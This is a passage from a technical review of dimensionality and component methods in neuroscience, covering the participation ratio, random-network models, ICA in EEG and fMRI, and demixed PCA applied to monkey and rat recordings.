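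Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to behaviour. But the number of reliable dimensions kept growing without levelling off as the researchers included more neurons, and the additional dimensions had no immediate link to behaviour. Manley and colleagues interpret them as internal variables, possibly cognitive ones. SVCA tests only whether two groups of neurons share a signal, so it cannot confirm this interpretation. The test is also weaker when the held-out time points are close to those used for fitting, because slow activity changes little between them. *A detailed investigation of Shared Variance Component Analysis* notes that SVCA and PCA have given contradictory results on how dimensionality grows with the number of neurons.

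Earlier studies had mostly measured which dimensions hold most of the variance, and even in the million-neuron result, half of the variance lies in only 16 dimensions. Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* therefore goes too far in presenting that result as evidence that technological limitations had misled the field.

Part of the contradiction is about weighting. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, rewrite the participation ratio using the covariances between neurons:

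D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

Here N is the number of neurons, m is the average covariance between pairs, s is the spread of those covariances, and v is the spread of the neurons' variances, all relative to the average variance. If v and m are zero and s is 0.1, individual pairs are only weakly correlated. A hundred neurons then have a participation ratio of 50, and 10,000 neurons have a ratio of 99. The ratio can't exceed 100 however many neurons there are, because the weak correlations accumulate as the population grows.

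Dahmen and colleagues tested the formula on imaging data from mouse frontal cortex. They extrapolated from 275 neurons to predict the participation ratio of samples of up to 10,000, and came within one standard deviation on average. In mouse visual cortex, they estimate that the participation ratio levels off by a few thousand neurons, at a value in the hundreds or more. They add that a method that counts every reliable component equally, like the one Manley and colleagues used, may behave differently. So the participation ratio can level off while the number of detectable components keeps growing.

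### Random networks and short recordings

If activity is low-dimensional by some measure, the next question is whether the brain needs special wiring to make it so. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, tested this with a network that has no design at all. The input current hᵢ of each neuron follows

dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼrⱼ + fᵢ

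The firing rate rⱼ is an S-shaped function of neuron j's current. The connection strengths Jᵢⱼ are random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N. When g is above 1, the network fluctuates chaotically without any input. The constant random input fᵢ represents the behavioural context, and stronger input suppresses the chaos.

Earlier calculations for such networks assumed an endless recording. Zhao and colleagues derived what a recording of length T would show. When T is several times the correlation time τ, their formula simplifies to

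1/D(T) ≈ 1/D(∞) + τ/T

A reach lasts about a second (T) and cortical activity has a correlation time of about 100 milliseconds (τ), so τ/T is about 0.1. At that ratio, a network whose activity would span 50 dimensions in an endless recording appears to have 8.3, and one whose activity would span 500 appears to have only 9.8.

Zhao and colleagues compared their model, with 800 neurons and g = 3, to the motor cortex data from Gao and colleagues. For windows longer than the correlation time, the random network's dimensionality could be as low as the monkeys'. For shorter windows, the two dimensionalities did not match, which the researchers attribute to single-neuron details they left out. They advise caution about the agreement when inputs are strong enough to almost completely suppress the chaos, because the theory is least accurate there.

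The match shows that random connections are sufficient to explain the number of dimensions, but not that motor cortex is wired randomly. The model's predictions for these recordings span only about three dimensions, and even unconnected neurons would produce activity with nearly the same number of dimensions. The model also agreed with recordings from prefrontal cortex over a growing number of contexts. This is weaker evidence because the experimenters counted the components needed to explain 80 per cent of the variance, while the model predicts the participation ratio.

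The researchers therefore propose harder tests. In the model, the dimensionality of the fluctuations first rises by about half as the input gets stronger, then falls. Detecting this would require recording 800 neurons in a constant context for much more than 80 seconds. In a one-second window, a rise from 100 to 150 dimensions would increase the measured value only from 9.1 to 9.4.

Another test compares activity in two contexts. Similar inputs produce similar average activity in the model, but as the inputs get stronger, the main directions of fluctuation around the two averages soon diverge. These directions depend on correlations between neurons, so they are more sensitive to the wiring than the averages are. A short recording reduces the measured similarity of the directions and the similarity expected by chance in the same proportion, so the comparison is still possible. This makes it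 the more practical test, especially if experimenters use light to control the inputs.

A third prediction is about how the dimensionality of the average responses should grow with the number of contexts. A clear departure from any of these predictions would be evidence of structure beyond random connections. Zhao and colleagues also ask experimenters to report dimensionality for several window lengths, along with the correlation time.

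### Embedding and intrinsic dimension

Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?*, argues that much of the dispute comes from using one word for different quantities. The embedding dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain the activity. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface where the activity lies. Perich gives the example of an article printed on a sheet of paper that is then folded into an origami crane. The sheet has an intrinsic dimension of two, but the crane has an embedding dimension of three. PCA would reveal the crane's shape, but reading the article requires a method that can unfold the paper.

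Each grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. When researchers applied PCA to the activity of hundreds of grid cells in rats, they found that it occupied about six dimensions. They then used UMAP, a nonlinear method, and found that the activity lay on a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut.

Geometry explains why grid-cell activity spans six dimensions but lies on a two-dimensional surface. An idealised grid cell's firing pattern is the sum of three waves across the floor, at 60 degrees to one another. Different cells have the same waves with different shifts. Any shifted wave is a mixture of a sine and a cosine, so three waves need six axes. But the rat's position has only two coordinates, and these determine where the animal is within all three waves. Moving by one lattice spacing returns the activity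 to where it started, which closes the surface into a torus.

Theorists had predicted the torus, and position on it could be used to decode the animal's navigation very accurately. Without this support, a doughnut-shaped plot from a method as flexible as UMAP would be weak evidence.

Perich's distinction means that neural activity can have a simple description even when PCA finds many components. The activity of 1,000 neurons could need 900 components and still lie on a curved surface with few coordinates. Perich takes no position on any particular brain area, but expects both kinds of dimension to exceed the early estimates from constrained tasks. The distinction does not resolve the whole dispute, because Gao, Stringer, Manley and Zhao and their colleagues all used linear measures. Their results differ for other reasons, such as the stimulus, the length of the recording and the weight given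 to small components.

### What a count can show about wiring

A dimension count can still provide evidence about a circuit if the researcher is willing to assume a model. For a broad class of random networks, Dahmen and colleagues derive

D/N = (1 − R²)²

R measures how strongly the network's activity feeds back on itself, and the network becomes unstable when R reaches 1. The activity has 13 per cent as many dimensions as there are neurons at R = 0.8, and 3.6 per cent as many at R = 0.9. The researchers inferred from half-hour recordings of spontaneous activity in mouse visual cortex that R was above 0.8 in 93 per cent of the activity states they identified. They corrected for the limited amount of data, which would otherwise inflate the spread of the covariances and make the dimensionality level off too early.

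From measurements of more than 32,000 possible connections between pairs of neurons, they also predicted that more active inhibitory neurons would strengthen the feedback and lower the dimensionality. The recordings showed this trend, although dimensionality varied widely at any given level of inhibition. Shared input from elsewhere can also make neurons' activity correlated, but models that included such input still fit the data only when feedback was strong.

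This is compatible with the results of Zhao and colleagues. Networks with strong random connections have few dimensions relative to their size, so a low count can result from strong feedback without any purposeful arrangement. R also does not identify which neurons connect to which, since many different wirings have the same R.

Whether few dimensions are useful is a separate question. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained networks to predict ten-dimensional signals generated by three-dimensional systems. Only the networks with an additional trained layer could predict systems they had never seen. The layer worked best with ten units, as many as the input had dimensions, but its activity occupied only about three dimensions. So the benefit came from learning a compact description, which did not require a narrow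 layer.

When researchers record neural activity without intervening, they also can't determine from the number of dimensions whether the circuit is unable to produce activity outside a subspace or the task just didn't require it. They have examined this by using brain-computer interfaces to reward animals for producing activity outside their usual subspace.

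## Independent component analysis and when sources can be told apart

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover separate signals from sensors that each pick up a mixture of them. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) uses the standard example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker. In the equation X = AS + E, the rows of S are the voices and A holds the weights. Basic ICA leaves out the remainder E and has to find both A and S from their product.

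Many pairs of A and S fit the recording equally well, as in the three-neuron example. ICA chooses the pair in which the strengths in S are as close as possible to statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about another. *An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1995) used a neural network based on this idea to separate mixtures of up to ten speakers.

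Independence is a stronger condition than the zero correlation that PCA provides. Suppose a pair of signals takes the values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often. The signals are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is 1, the other must be 0.

### Whitening and rotation

Most ICA algorithms work in two steps. The first, whitening, finds the principal components of the centred data and divides each by its standard deviation, so that the resulting signals are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. If the sources are independent, the second step then only has to undo a rotation, apart from changes of sign. For two signals, that rotation is a single angle, and for 71 electrodes and 71 sources, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from 5,041 to 2,485.

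Correlations cannot determine that angle, because whitened data stay uncorrelated under any rotation. ICA uses the shape of the distributions instead. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian, or bell curve, than the variables themselves. The algorithm therefore rotates the data until the outputs are as far from Gaussian as possible. Hyvärinen and Oja show that, for uncorrelated outputs, this is equivalent to minimising the mutual information between them. Mutual information measures dependence and is zero only when the outputs are independent.

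One measure of distance from a Gaussian is excess kurtosis. For a signal y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

where E[ ] is the average. A Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0. Signals that are usually near zero but occasionally very large have positive values and are called super-Gaussian. Flat distributions have negative values and are called sub-Gaussian. A uniform distribution, in which every value within a range is equally likely, has an average fourth power of 1.8 and so an excess kurtosis of −1.2.

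If s₁ and s₂ are independent uniform sources, rotating by an angle θ gives the output s₁cos(θ) + s₂sin(θ), with an excess kurtosis of

−1.2 × (cos⁴(θ) + sin⁴(θ))

| Angle away from source 1 | Two uniform sources | Two Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (source 1 alone) | −1.2 | 0 |
| 15° | −1.05 | 0 |
| 30° | −0.75 | 0 |
| 45° (equal mixture) | −0.6 | 0 |
| 90° (source 2 alone) | −1.2 | 0 |

For the uniform sources, the algorithm can find the right angle by looking for the most extreme kurtosis. For the Gaussian sources, every angle gives the same value, and no other measure of shape would help. The joint density of two independent Gaussians with equal variance is

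p(x₁, x₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is perfectly round and looks the same after any rotation.

Kurtosis is easy to calculate but sensitive to outliers. A single value of 10 among 1,000 samples raises it to at least 7. FastICA, a popular algorithm, can use either kurtosis or more robust measures. Bell and Sejnowski's Infomax method passes each output through an S-shaped function and maximises the entropy of the results. The choice of function amounts to an assumption about how the sources are distributed. Hyvärinen and Oja note that a rough match is enough, but that assuming super-Gaussian sources when they are sub-Gaussian can give completely wrong results.

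### The conditions for a unique answer

According to Hyvärinen (2013), *Independent component analysis*, a review of later developments, the ICA model is identifiable if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and the mixing matrix is square and invertible, which requires as many sensors as sources. The data then determine everything except the order, sign and scale of the components. One Gaussian source is allowed, because finding all the others fixes its direction too. If there are several, ICA can still find the non-Gaussian sources but cannot separate the Gaussian ones from each other.

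Researchers can relax the condition on the number of sensors, but standard ICA never returns more components than sensors. With 71 scalp electrodes, it returns at most 71 components, however many sources the brain contains.

When the conditions fail, the algorithm still returns the least Gaussian directions, without any warning. These may be useful summaries but need not be sources. Even two Gaussian sources will have slightly non-zero kurtosis in a finite recording, and the algorithm will return whichever angle happens to make the kurtosis largest.

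### Eye blinks and dipoles in EEG

Scalp EEG suits the model well because electrical signals from the brain, eyes and muscles reach the electrodes almost instantly and add together. Each column of A shows how strongly one component reaches each electrode, and analysts plot it as a scalp map. To remove eye blinks, they look for a component whose map peaks near the eyes and whose strength jumps at every blink. They set its strength to zero and rebuild the recording from the remaining components. This also removes any brain activity that ICA mixed into the blink component.

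*Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar* (Delorme, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) tested whether ICA finds physically plausible sources. If a small patch of cortex is active in synchrony, its pattern on the scalp should closely resemble that of a single current dipole, a pair of opposite electrical poles. The study applied 22 algorithms to 13 recordings from 71 electrodes. It measured how much mutual information each algorithm removed, and how many of its scalp maps a single dipole could reproduce with less than 10 per cent of the variance left over.

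AMICA, which also learns the distribution of each source, removed the most mutual information. Nearly half of its maps met the dipole criterion, compared with 4 per cent for PCA. Across 18 algorithms, mutual information removed accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the share of maps that met a stricter dipole threshold of 5 per cent. The algorithms had no information about electrode positions, so this agreement was not built into the method.

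The relationship is weaker than that figure suggests. The figure describes averages over all the recordings, and within single recordings the corresponding figure averaged 64 per cent. It also leaves out four algorithms that do not follow the trend. Three of them removed less mutual information than PCA, yet between 27 and 40 per cent of their maps met the 10 per cent criterion. The fourth was sphering, a form of whitening without the rotation. For sphering, 87 per cent of maps met the criterion, simply because each map peaks at one electrode and so looks like that of a dipole just below the scalp.

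A dipole-like map from ICA is therefore reasonable evidence of a compact source, but the source may not be in the brain, so analysts also look at the component's time course, frequency spectrum and dipole position. A component with a peak near 10 cycles per second and a dipole at the back of the head is probably brain activity. One that fits best with a dipole in each eye is probably a blink, and one confined to a single electrode is probably a loose contact. Delorme and colleagues say that brain and non-brain components are typically straightforward to distinguish. *A dynamic generative model can extract interpretable oscillatory components* (Das, He and Purdon, 2024) is more critical, because interpretation usually depends on experts' subjective visual inspection.

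### Networks in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain called voxels. Because a scan usually has many more voxels than time points, researchers generally use spatial ICA. Spatial ICA treats voxels as samples and looks for brain maps that are independent of one another, each with its own time course. McKeown and colleagues introduced ICA to fMRI in 1998, using the Infomax algorithm.

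ICA does not need a timetable of what the person was doing, so researchers can apply it to scans of people at rest. The components often resemble networks, meaning sets of regions whose signals rise and fall together. *A Window into the Brain* (2015), a review of psychiatric fMRI, lists detecting these resting-state networks and reducing artefacts among the most useful applications of ICA. In a task experiment, analysts can identify the relevant component by comparing its time course with the timing of the task. With resting scans they have no task timing to compare against, so they rely more on where the component appears in the brain to label it.

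Voices in a room are independent because the speakers do not coordinate their sounds. Brain maps have no comparable physical reason to be independent, so researchers disputed why ICA works on fMRI.

### Independence or sparseness?

Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that Infomax and FastICA succeed because they find sparse maps, in which only a small share of voxels is active, rather than independent ones. Sparse maps with little overlap are also nearly independent, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart on ordinary scans. They therefore constructed examples in which sparseness and independence differed.

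They began with two artificial maps on a grid of 100 by 100 voxels. Each map had a rectangular box of active voxels, with higher values on average than the background. The boxes covered 15 and 20 per cent of the grid and overlapped in 300 voxels. The overlap was 20 per cent of the first box's 1,500 voxels, the same as the second box's share of the whole grid. Knowing whether a voxel was active in one map therefore gave no information about whether it was active in the other, so the maps were independent.

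Infomax and FastICA both separated the maps when the active values varied widely. When the researchers halved that spread, both failed, although the maps were still independent. The researchers then moved one box so that the two no longer overlapped. This made the maps dependent, since a voxel active in one was never active in the other, but both algorithms succeeded. A more flexible algorithm that learned the distributions succeeded with the independent maps but did less well with the separated ones. With small boxes covering 4 and 5 per cent of the grid, Infomax and FastICA succeeded whether or not the boxes overlapped.

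Daubechies and colleagues also scanned three people who watched two flashing wedges, each covering a third of a disc. They varied how much the wedges overlapped and used separate scans of each wedge to establish the correct maps. Within the part of the brain that responded to the disc, the maps should be roughly independent when the overlap is a third of each wedge. Neither algorithm did convincingly better with that overlap. But in most cases both improved when the analysis included more of the brain, which made the active areas a smaller share of the region analyzed and the maps less independent.

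In their reply, *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) pointed out that a source in ICA is the whole map, including the background. In the failed examples, the values across the whole map had two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero. The version of FastICA tested relies on kurtosis, so it had little information for separating the sources, while the default Infomax assumes a single-peaked, super-Gaussian distribution. Both algorithms should be expected to fail on these examples, whether or not they select for independence.

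To test this, they generated independent sources with the same distributions as the boxes and mixed them in random proportions. They also included a very large box that covered nearly the whole map, and they added two algorithms, Infomax set for sub-Gaussian sources and ICA-EBM, which adapts to a wide range of distributions. The last four columns show the average separation error, where 0 is perfect and anything below 0.1 is good.

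| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Default Infomax | Sub-Gaussian Infomax | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

ICA-EBM separated every pair. The default algorithms did best with the very large box, which Calhoun and colleagues count as the least sparse case.

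The reply also pointed out that sources Daubechies and colleagues had described as sparse and Gaussian were not Gaussian. Both algorithms had separated these sources, which Daubechies and colleagues argued should be impossible if the algorithms depend on independence. But each source switched at random between a wide Gaussian and a narrow one. Unlike adding two independent Gaussian variables, which produces another Gaussian, this switching produces a distribution with a sharp peak and heavy tails. The sources had an excess kurtosis above 3, so ICA should have been able to separate them.

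Calhoun and colleagues have the stronger argument about independence. Algorithms with suitable assumptions can separate independent sources that are not sparse, so the box failures do not show that ICA in general selects for sparseness. Calhoun and colleagues accept that ICA performs badly when its assumptions are wrong and that it can sometimes separate dependent sources, and they say specialists already knew both.

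Their very large box is less decisive than it appears, because almost all of its voxels are active and the few background voxels are the exceptions. ICA subtracts the average first, which makes a map with a few unusually low values as sparse as one with a few unusually high values. Calhoun and colleagues themselves show that sparseness depends on which value counts as zero. In this sense, preferring super-Gaussian sources is close to preferring sparse ones. Daubechies and colleagues show that one common assumption about the sources leads to the same penalty that sparse methods use. Similar reasoning applies to the edge-like filters that ICA learns from natural images.

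The reply did not repeat the wedge experiment, and its results are hard to interpret. An idealised map that is on in a third of its voxels and off elsewhere has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, compared with about +15 if only 5 per cent are on. Including more of the brain made the maps sparser and brought them closer to the distributions the default Infomax is designed for, so either change could explain the improvement.

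An ICA map in an fMRI study is therefore not evidence that the brain contains independent processes. Hyvärinen sees little value in testing whether the components are independent, since ICA often works when they are not. He thinks it matters more whether they correspond to something real in the data.

### Repeated runs and the number of components

Most ICA algorithms start from a random rotation and improve it step by step. They can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so a different start may give different components. Hyvärinen recommends running the algorithm from many starting points and on randomly resampled versions of the data. The analyst then has to match the components across runs, because they come out in arbitrary order.

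ICASSO, a software package, checks whether components are stable across repeated runs by clustering them. If an analyst extracts 20 components in each of 50 runs, ICASSO groups the 1,000 results by similarity. A stable component forms a tight cluster with one member from each run, while an unstable one forms a loose cluster or merges with others. Stability is also a concern for sparse autoencoders, because retraining can produce different features.

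Rerunning independent component analysis from different starting points tests only the algorithm. With two Gaussian sources, every run on the same recording might find the same accidental peak in kurtosis. Resampling the data would reveal the problem, because the peak would move. Separate recordings provide a stronger test, and Hyvärinen describes a method that calculates the probability that components from different people would match if the rotations after whitening were random. A component that passes may still be an artefact, because some artefacts, such as those from blinking, occur in everyone.

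Analysts choose the number of components separately, usually by keeping a limited number of principal components before the rotation. Suppose two brain regions are as strongly correlated as the two neurons in the earlier PCA example, whose shared activity explained 90 per cent of the variance. ICA can return only one network containing both regions if the analyst keeps just the first principal component, but it may return two if the analyst keeps both. In resting-state fMRI, the default mode network often appears as one map when analysts keep few components and splits into front and back parts when they keep more.

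Both versions can be stable over repeated runs, so ICASSO cannot determine which number of components is right. The number of networks in an ICA study partly depends on how finely the analyst chose to divide the brain. Extracting too many components also risks overlearning, in which the algorithm finds non-Gaussian patterns that arise by chance in a limited sample. A sensible check is to change the number of components and see which ones still appear. Daubechies and colleagues did this by raising the number of principal components and confirming that the contrast of the resulting maps did not change.

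### Using time to separate Gaussian sources

Like PCA, standard ICA ignores the order of the samples, which is why it cannot separate Gaussian sources. If the sources change over time in different ways, the order of the samples provides the information needed to separate them.

After whitening, write the signals as z = Qs, where Q is the unknown rotation. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations of each source with itself at some time lag, the covariance of z at that lag is

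Q diag(ρ₁, ρ₂) Qᵀ

where diag(ρ₁, ρ₂) is a matrix with those two numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvectors of this product are the columns of Q, provided that ρ₁ and ρ₂ differ. For steady rhythms of 10 and 12 cycles per second, the correlations at a lag of 25 milliseconds are 0 and −0.31, so the sources can be told apart even if both have Gaussian distributions. SOBI, one of the algorithms that Delorme and colleagues tested, combines many lags. In their recordings, though, only about a quarter of its maps were dipole-like, fewer than for the best ICA algorithms.

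Das and colleagues also specify how each source behaves over time. Their method, oscillation component analysis, models a source as a point that circles the origin at its own frequency, moves slightly inward at each time step and receives a random Gaussian push. Each electrode records a weighted sum of these oscillators plus noise. The method fits models with different numbers of oscillators and selects one by approximating how probable the data are under each model.

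In a simulated EEG recording with three independent rhythms, ICA mixed the rhythms together, while the new method recovered all three. The test favoured the new method because the simulated rhythms followed almost the same equations as its model. Das and colleagues also report that ICA mixed slow and 10 Hz rhythms in a real EEG recording and that their method separated them, but the true sources in that recording are unknown.

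A detailed source model also limits what we can conclude from the components. Every component in this method is an oscillator by construction, so finding oscillators is not evidence that the brain contains them. The number of components can also be misleading. In a volunteer given the anaesthetic propofol, the method selected 30 components before the drug and at the lower dose, but 50 at the higher dose. Das and colleagues suggest that this may reflect networks breaking into fragments. But describing a single rhythm with an irregular waveform can also require several oscillators, so the increase could instead mean that the waves changed shape.

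## Demixed PCA: separating activity by task variable

PCA and ICA find components without using information about what the animal saw or did. When the analyst compares the components with the task afterwards, one component often varies with several task variables. Demixed PCA (dPCA) uses the task's labels from the start to find components that each vary with one variable. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues published the current version in 2016, in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. dPCA's components are easier to interpret than those of PCA, but their names come from the analyst's labels, which can be incomplete or misleading.

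### Mixed neurons and mixed components

One dataset that Kobak and colleagues analysed was recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys as they compared two vibrations. A monkey felt the first vibration on a fingertip, waited three seconds, felt the second, and pressed one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. The first vibration had one of six frequencies and the monkey made one of two decisions, which gave 12 conditions.

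Many of the 832 neurons had mixed selectivity for the frequency and the decision. PCA does not undo this mixing, because it finds directions of high variance whatever the source of that variance. To measure the mixing, Kobak and colleagues divided the variance of each neuron or component into four parts, due to time alone, the stimulus, the decision, and the interaction between stimulus and decision. Their demixing index is the largest part's share of the total, so it ranges from 0.25 for an evenly mixed component to 1 for a pure one. It averaged 0.55 for single neurons, 0.76 for the first 15 principal components and 0.98 for the first 15 demixed components. A high score is expected from a method designed to demix, but the demixed components also explained almost as much variance as the principal components.

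### Splitting one neuron's activity

dPCA begins by splitting each neuron's activity into averages. Suppose a neuron fires at 10, 14, 12 and 20 spikes per second in the four combinations of two stimuli and two decisions. Its overall mean is 14. It averages 12 for stimulus 1 and 16 for stimulus 2, so the stimulus moves it by 2 in either direction. It averages 11 for decision 1 and 17 for decision 2, so the decision moves it by 3. The interaction is whatever these effects leave unexplained.

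| Condition | Rate | Mean | Stimulus | Decision | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus 1, decision 1 | 10 | 14 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Stimulus 1, decision 2 | 14 | 14 | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| Stimulus 2, decision 1 | 12 | 14 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Stimulus 2, decision 2 | 20 | 14 | +2 | +3 | +1 |

The parts are uncorrelated across the four conditions, so their variances add. The stimulus contributes 4, the decision 9 and the interaction 1, so the neuron's total variance is 14.

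In a real recording, the analyst does this for every neuron at every moment. The average over all conditions at each moment is the condition-independent part, which shows how firing changes during a trial whatever the stimulus or decision. Subtracting each neuron's overall mean then gives

X = X_time + X_stimulus + X_decision + X_interaction + X_noise

Here the noise is the difference between each trial and the average for its condition. The stimulus part includes any change over time in the stimulus's effect, because Kobak and colleagues expect every signal to change during a trial. Statisticians use the same split in the analysis of variance.

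### Encoders and decoders

The split alone doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, since each part still has a row for every neuron. For each part, dPCA therefore looks for a few components that can rebuild it from the full recording. For the stimulus, it minimises

L = ‖X_stimulus − FDX‖²

The double bars mean squaring every entry of the difference and adding up the results. D is the decoder, the weights that combine the neurons' rates into the strength of a component. F is the encoder, the pattern across neurons that the component adds to the activity. In the equation X = AS + E, the encoder corresponds to a column of A, and applying the decoder to the recording gives a row of S.

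Because the parts are uncorrelated, the error splits into two terms:

L = ‖X_stimulus − FDX_stimulus‖² + ‖FD(X − X_stimulus)‖²

One term is the stimulus activity that the components fail to reproduce. The other is the activity that enters the components from time, the decision, the interaction and noise. Minimising the sum balances keeping the stimulus signal against excluding everything else.

PCA uses the same axis to read a component and to rebuild the data. An example with two neurons shows why this can prevent demixing. Suppose the stimulus signal s affects only neuron 1, while the decision signal d affects both neurons equally. Relative to their means, neuron 1 then fires at s + d and neuron 2 at d. The stimulus's encoder is (1, 0), but reading activity along that axis gives s + d, a mix of both signals. The decoder (1, −1) subtracts neuron 2's activity from neuron 1's and recovers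 s exactly.

If the stimulus and the decision both affected the neurons in the pattern (1, 1), no linear decoder could separate them. Some data therefore cannot be demixed linearly. *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing*, which applied dPCA to reaching movements, includes a proof that dPCA cannot turn components that differ between conditions into components that do not.

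The minimum can be computed exactly, so dPCA needs no random starts and cannot get stuck in a local optimum, as ICA can. The analyst predicts the stimulus part from the full recording by ordinary linear regression, then runs PCA on the predictions. The leading principal directions are the encoders, and combining them with the regression weights gives the decoders. In practice, the analyst also penalizes large weights to limit overfitting.

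### Results from four datasets

Kobak and colleagues applied dPCA to four existing datasets.

| Task | Recording | Neurons | Likely meaning of the interaction components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two vibrations | Monkey prefrontal cortex | 832 | Weak |
| Report whether two squares appeared in the same place | Monkey prefrontal cortex | 956 | Location of the second square |
| Choose a water port by odour | Rat orbitofrontal cortex | 437 | Reward or its absence |
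| Choose a water port by the main odour in a mixture | Rat orbitofrontal cortex | 214 | Reward, and confidence before it |

In every dataset, most of the variance was condition-independent. Kobak and colleagues put the share at 65 to 90 per cent after subtracting the noise they estimated in the averages. Studies that look only for neurons tuned to the stimulus or the decision usually leave this activity out. In the motor cortex study, the largest component was also mostly condition-invariant, at 94 per cent on average. Given the proof, these results make the invariance credible, but not the shape of the time course, because dPCA still runs PCA within each part and smooth activity can still produce phantom waves.

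To test whether each component carried information about its variable, Kobak and colleagues used it as a decoder. They held out one trial per neuron in each condition, fitted dPCA to the averages of the rest, and classified the held-out activity at each moment by the nearest class average. They repeated this 100 times with different held-out trials. Then they shuffled the trials between conditions 100 times and ran the whole procedure on each shuffle. They counted a component as informative when its accuracy exceeded that of every shuffle for at least 100 consecutive milliseconds.

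In the task with two squares, the decision components correctly classified 75 per cent of held-out trials as "same" or "different", compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This was about as accurate as the best earlier decoders. The experimenters had also recorded from prefrontal cortex before training, when the monkeys saw the same squares but had no decision to make. In those recordings, dPCA found stimulus components but no decision components, which is good evidence that it does not produce a component for every label it is given.

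The neurons came from many sessions, so each held-out "trial" combined activity from different days. The test therefore doesn't capture fluctuations that neurons share on a single trial, and these fluctuations could make decoding easier or harder for a downstream area.

An early account of the method, *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014), stated that all the measured variables could be read out along essentially perpendicular axes. The 2016 paper qualified this, reporting that 38 of 277 pairs of encoders for different variables (14 per cent) were clearly not perpendicular. Near-perpendicular encoders make the variables easy to separate, but they are weak evidence that the circuit is organised to separate them, because two random directions in a space with 832 axes are typically within about two degrees of a right angle. Bayones and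 colleagues nevertheless count near-perpendicular axes as informative, since dPCA does not force the axes for different variables to be perpendicular.

Separate components do not imply separate groups of cells. Kobak and colleagues clustered the neurons by their encoder weights and found a single cluster in every dataset.

### Extra components from small time shifts

In the vibration task, the second and third decision components looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one. Kobak and colleagues think these two components are probably artefacts of pooling neurons from different sessions, because a slightly shifted signal looks like a mix of the signal and its derivatives. They work out the effect on the covariance matrix in an appendix.

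Suppose the population carries only one signal, z(t), which neuron i expresses with strength aᵢ and early by a small time τᵢ (negative if late). Its activity is

yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

The approximation is the start of a Taylor expansion, and z′ is the slope of z. Writing a for the list of strengths and b for the list of products aᵢτᵢ, the population activity becomes

y(t) ≈ a z(t) + b z′(t)

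If a and b are perpendicular, which is roughly true when early and late shifts balance out, the covariance matrix is

C ≈ aaᵀ⟨z²⟩ + bbᵀ⟨z′²⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over time. The recording now has a second component, b, whose time course is the derivative of the true signal.

For a bell-shaped signal with standard deviation w, and shifts with standard deviation σ, the second component's variance is about σ²/(2w²) times that of the first. If w is 200 milliseconds, the ratio is about 3 per cent when σ is 50 milliseconds and roughly 12 per cent when σ is 100 milliseconds.

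The decoding test would not detect this artefact. A neuron's held-out trials come from the same session as its other trials, so they have the same shift. The derivative of a decision signal also changes sign with the decision, so it can predict the decision on held-out trials even though it isn't a second signal. Recording all the neurons at once removes shifts between sessions. If a derivative-shaped component remains, the neurons themselves may respond at slightly different times, in which case the component describes those delays.

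### Components with the wrong label

The "interaction" label in the table can be misleading, because in the task with two squares it covers activity that tracked the location of the second square. That square appeared either in the same place as the first or in the opposite place, so its location depended on the combination of the first location and the correct decision. Kobak and colleagues call these components stimulus components in disguise, since they appeared as interactions only because the second square had no label of its own.

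Reward caused the same problem in the rats. The neuron in the worked example has an interaction of +1 when the stimulus and decision have the same number, and −1 otherwise. If the matching choices are the correct ones, a neuron that responded only to reward would have exactly these values, without combining odour and choice.

The same doubt applies to the main labels. Kobak and colleagues note that the rats' "decision" components may reflect the direction of movement or the animal's position. In the vibration task, they analysed only correct trials, on which the decision depends on whether the second vibration was faster than the first. A neuron that simply fired more for faster vibrations during the second stimulus would therefore contribute to the decision part. More trials of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same averages.

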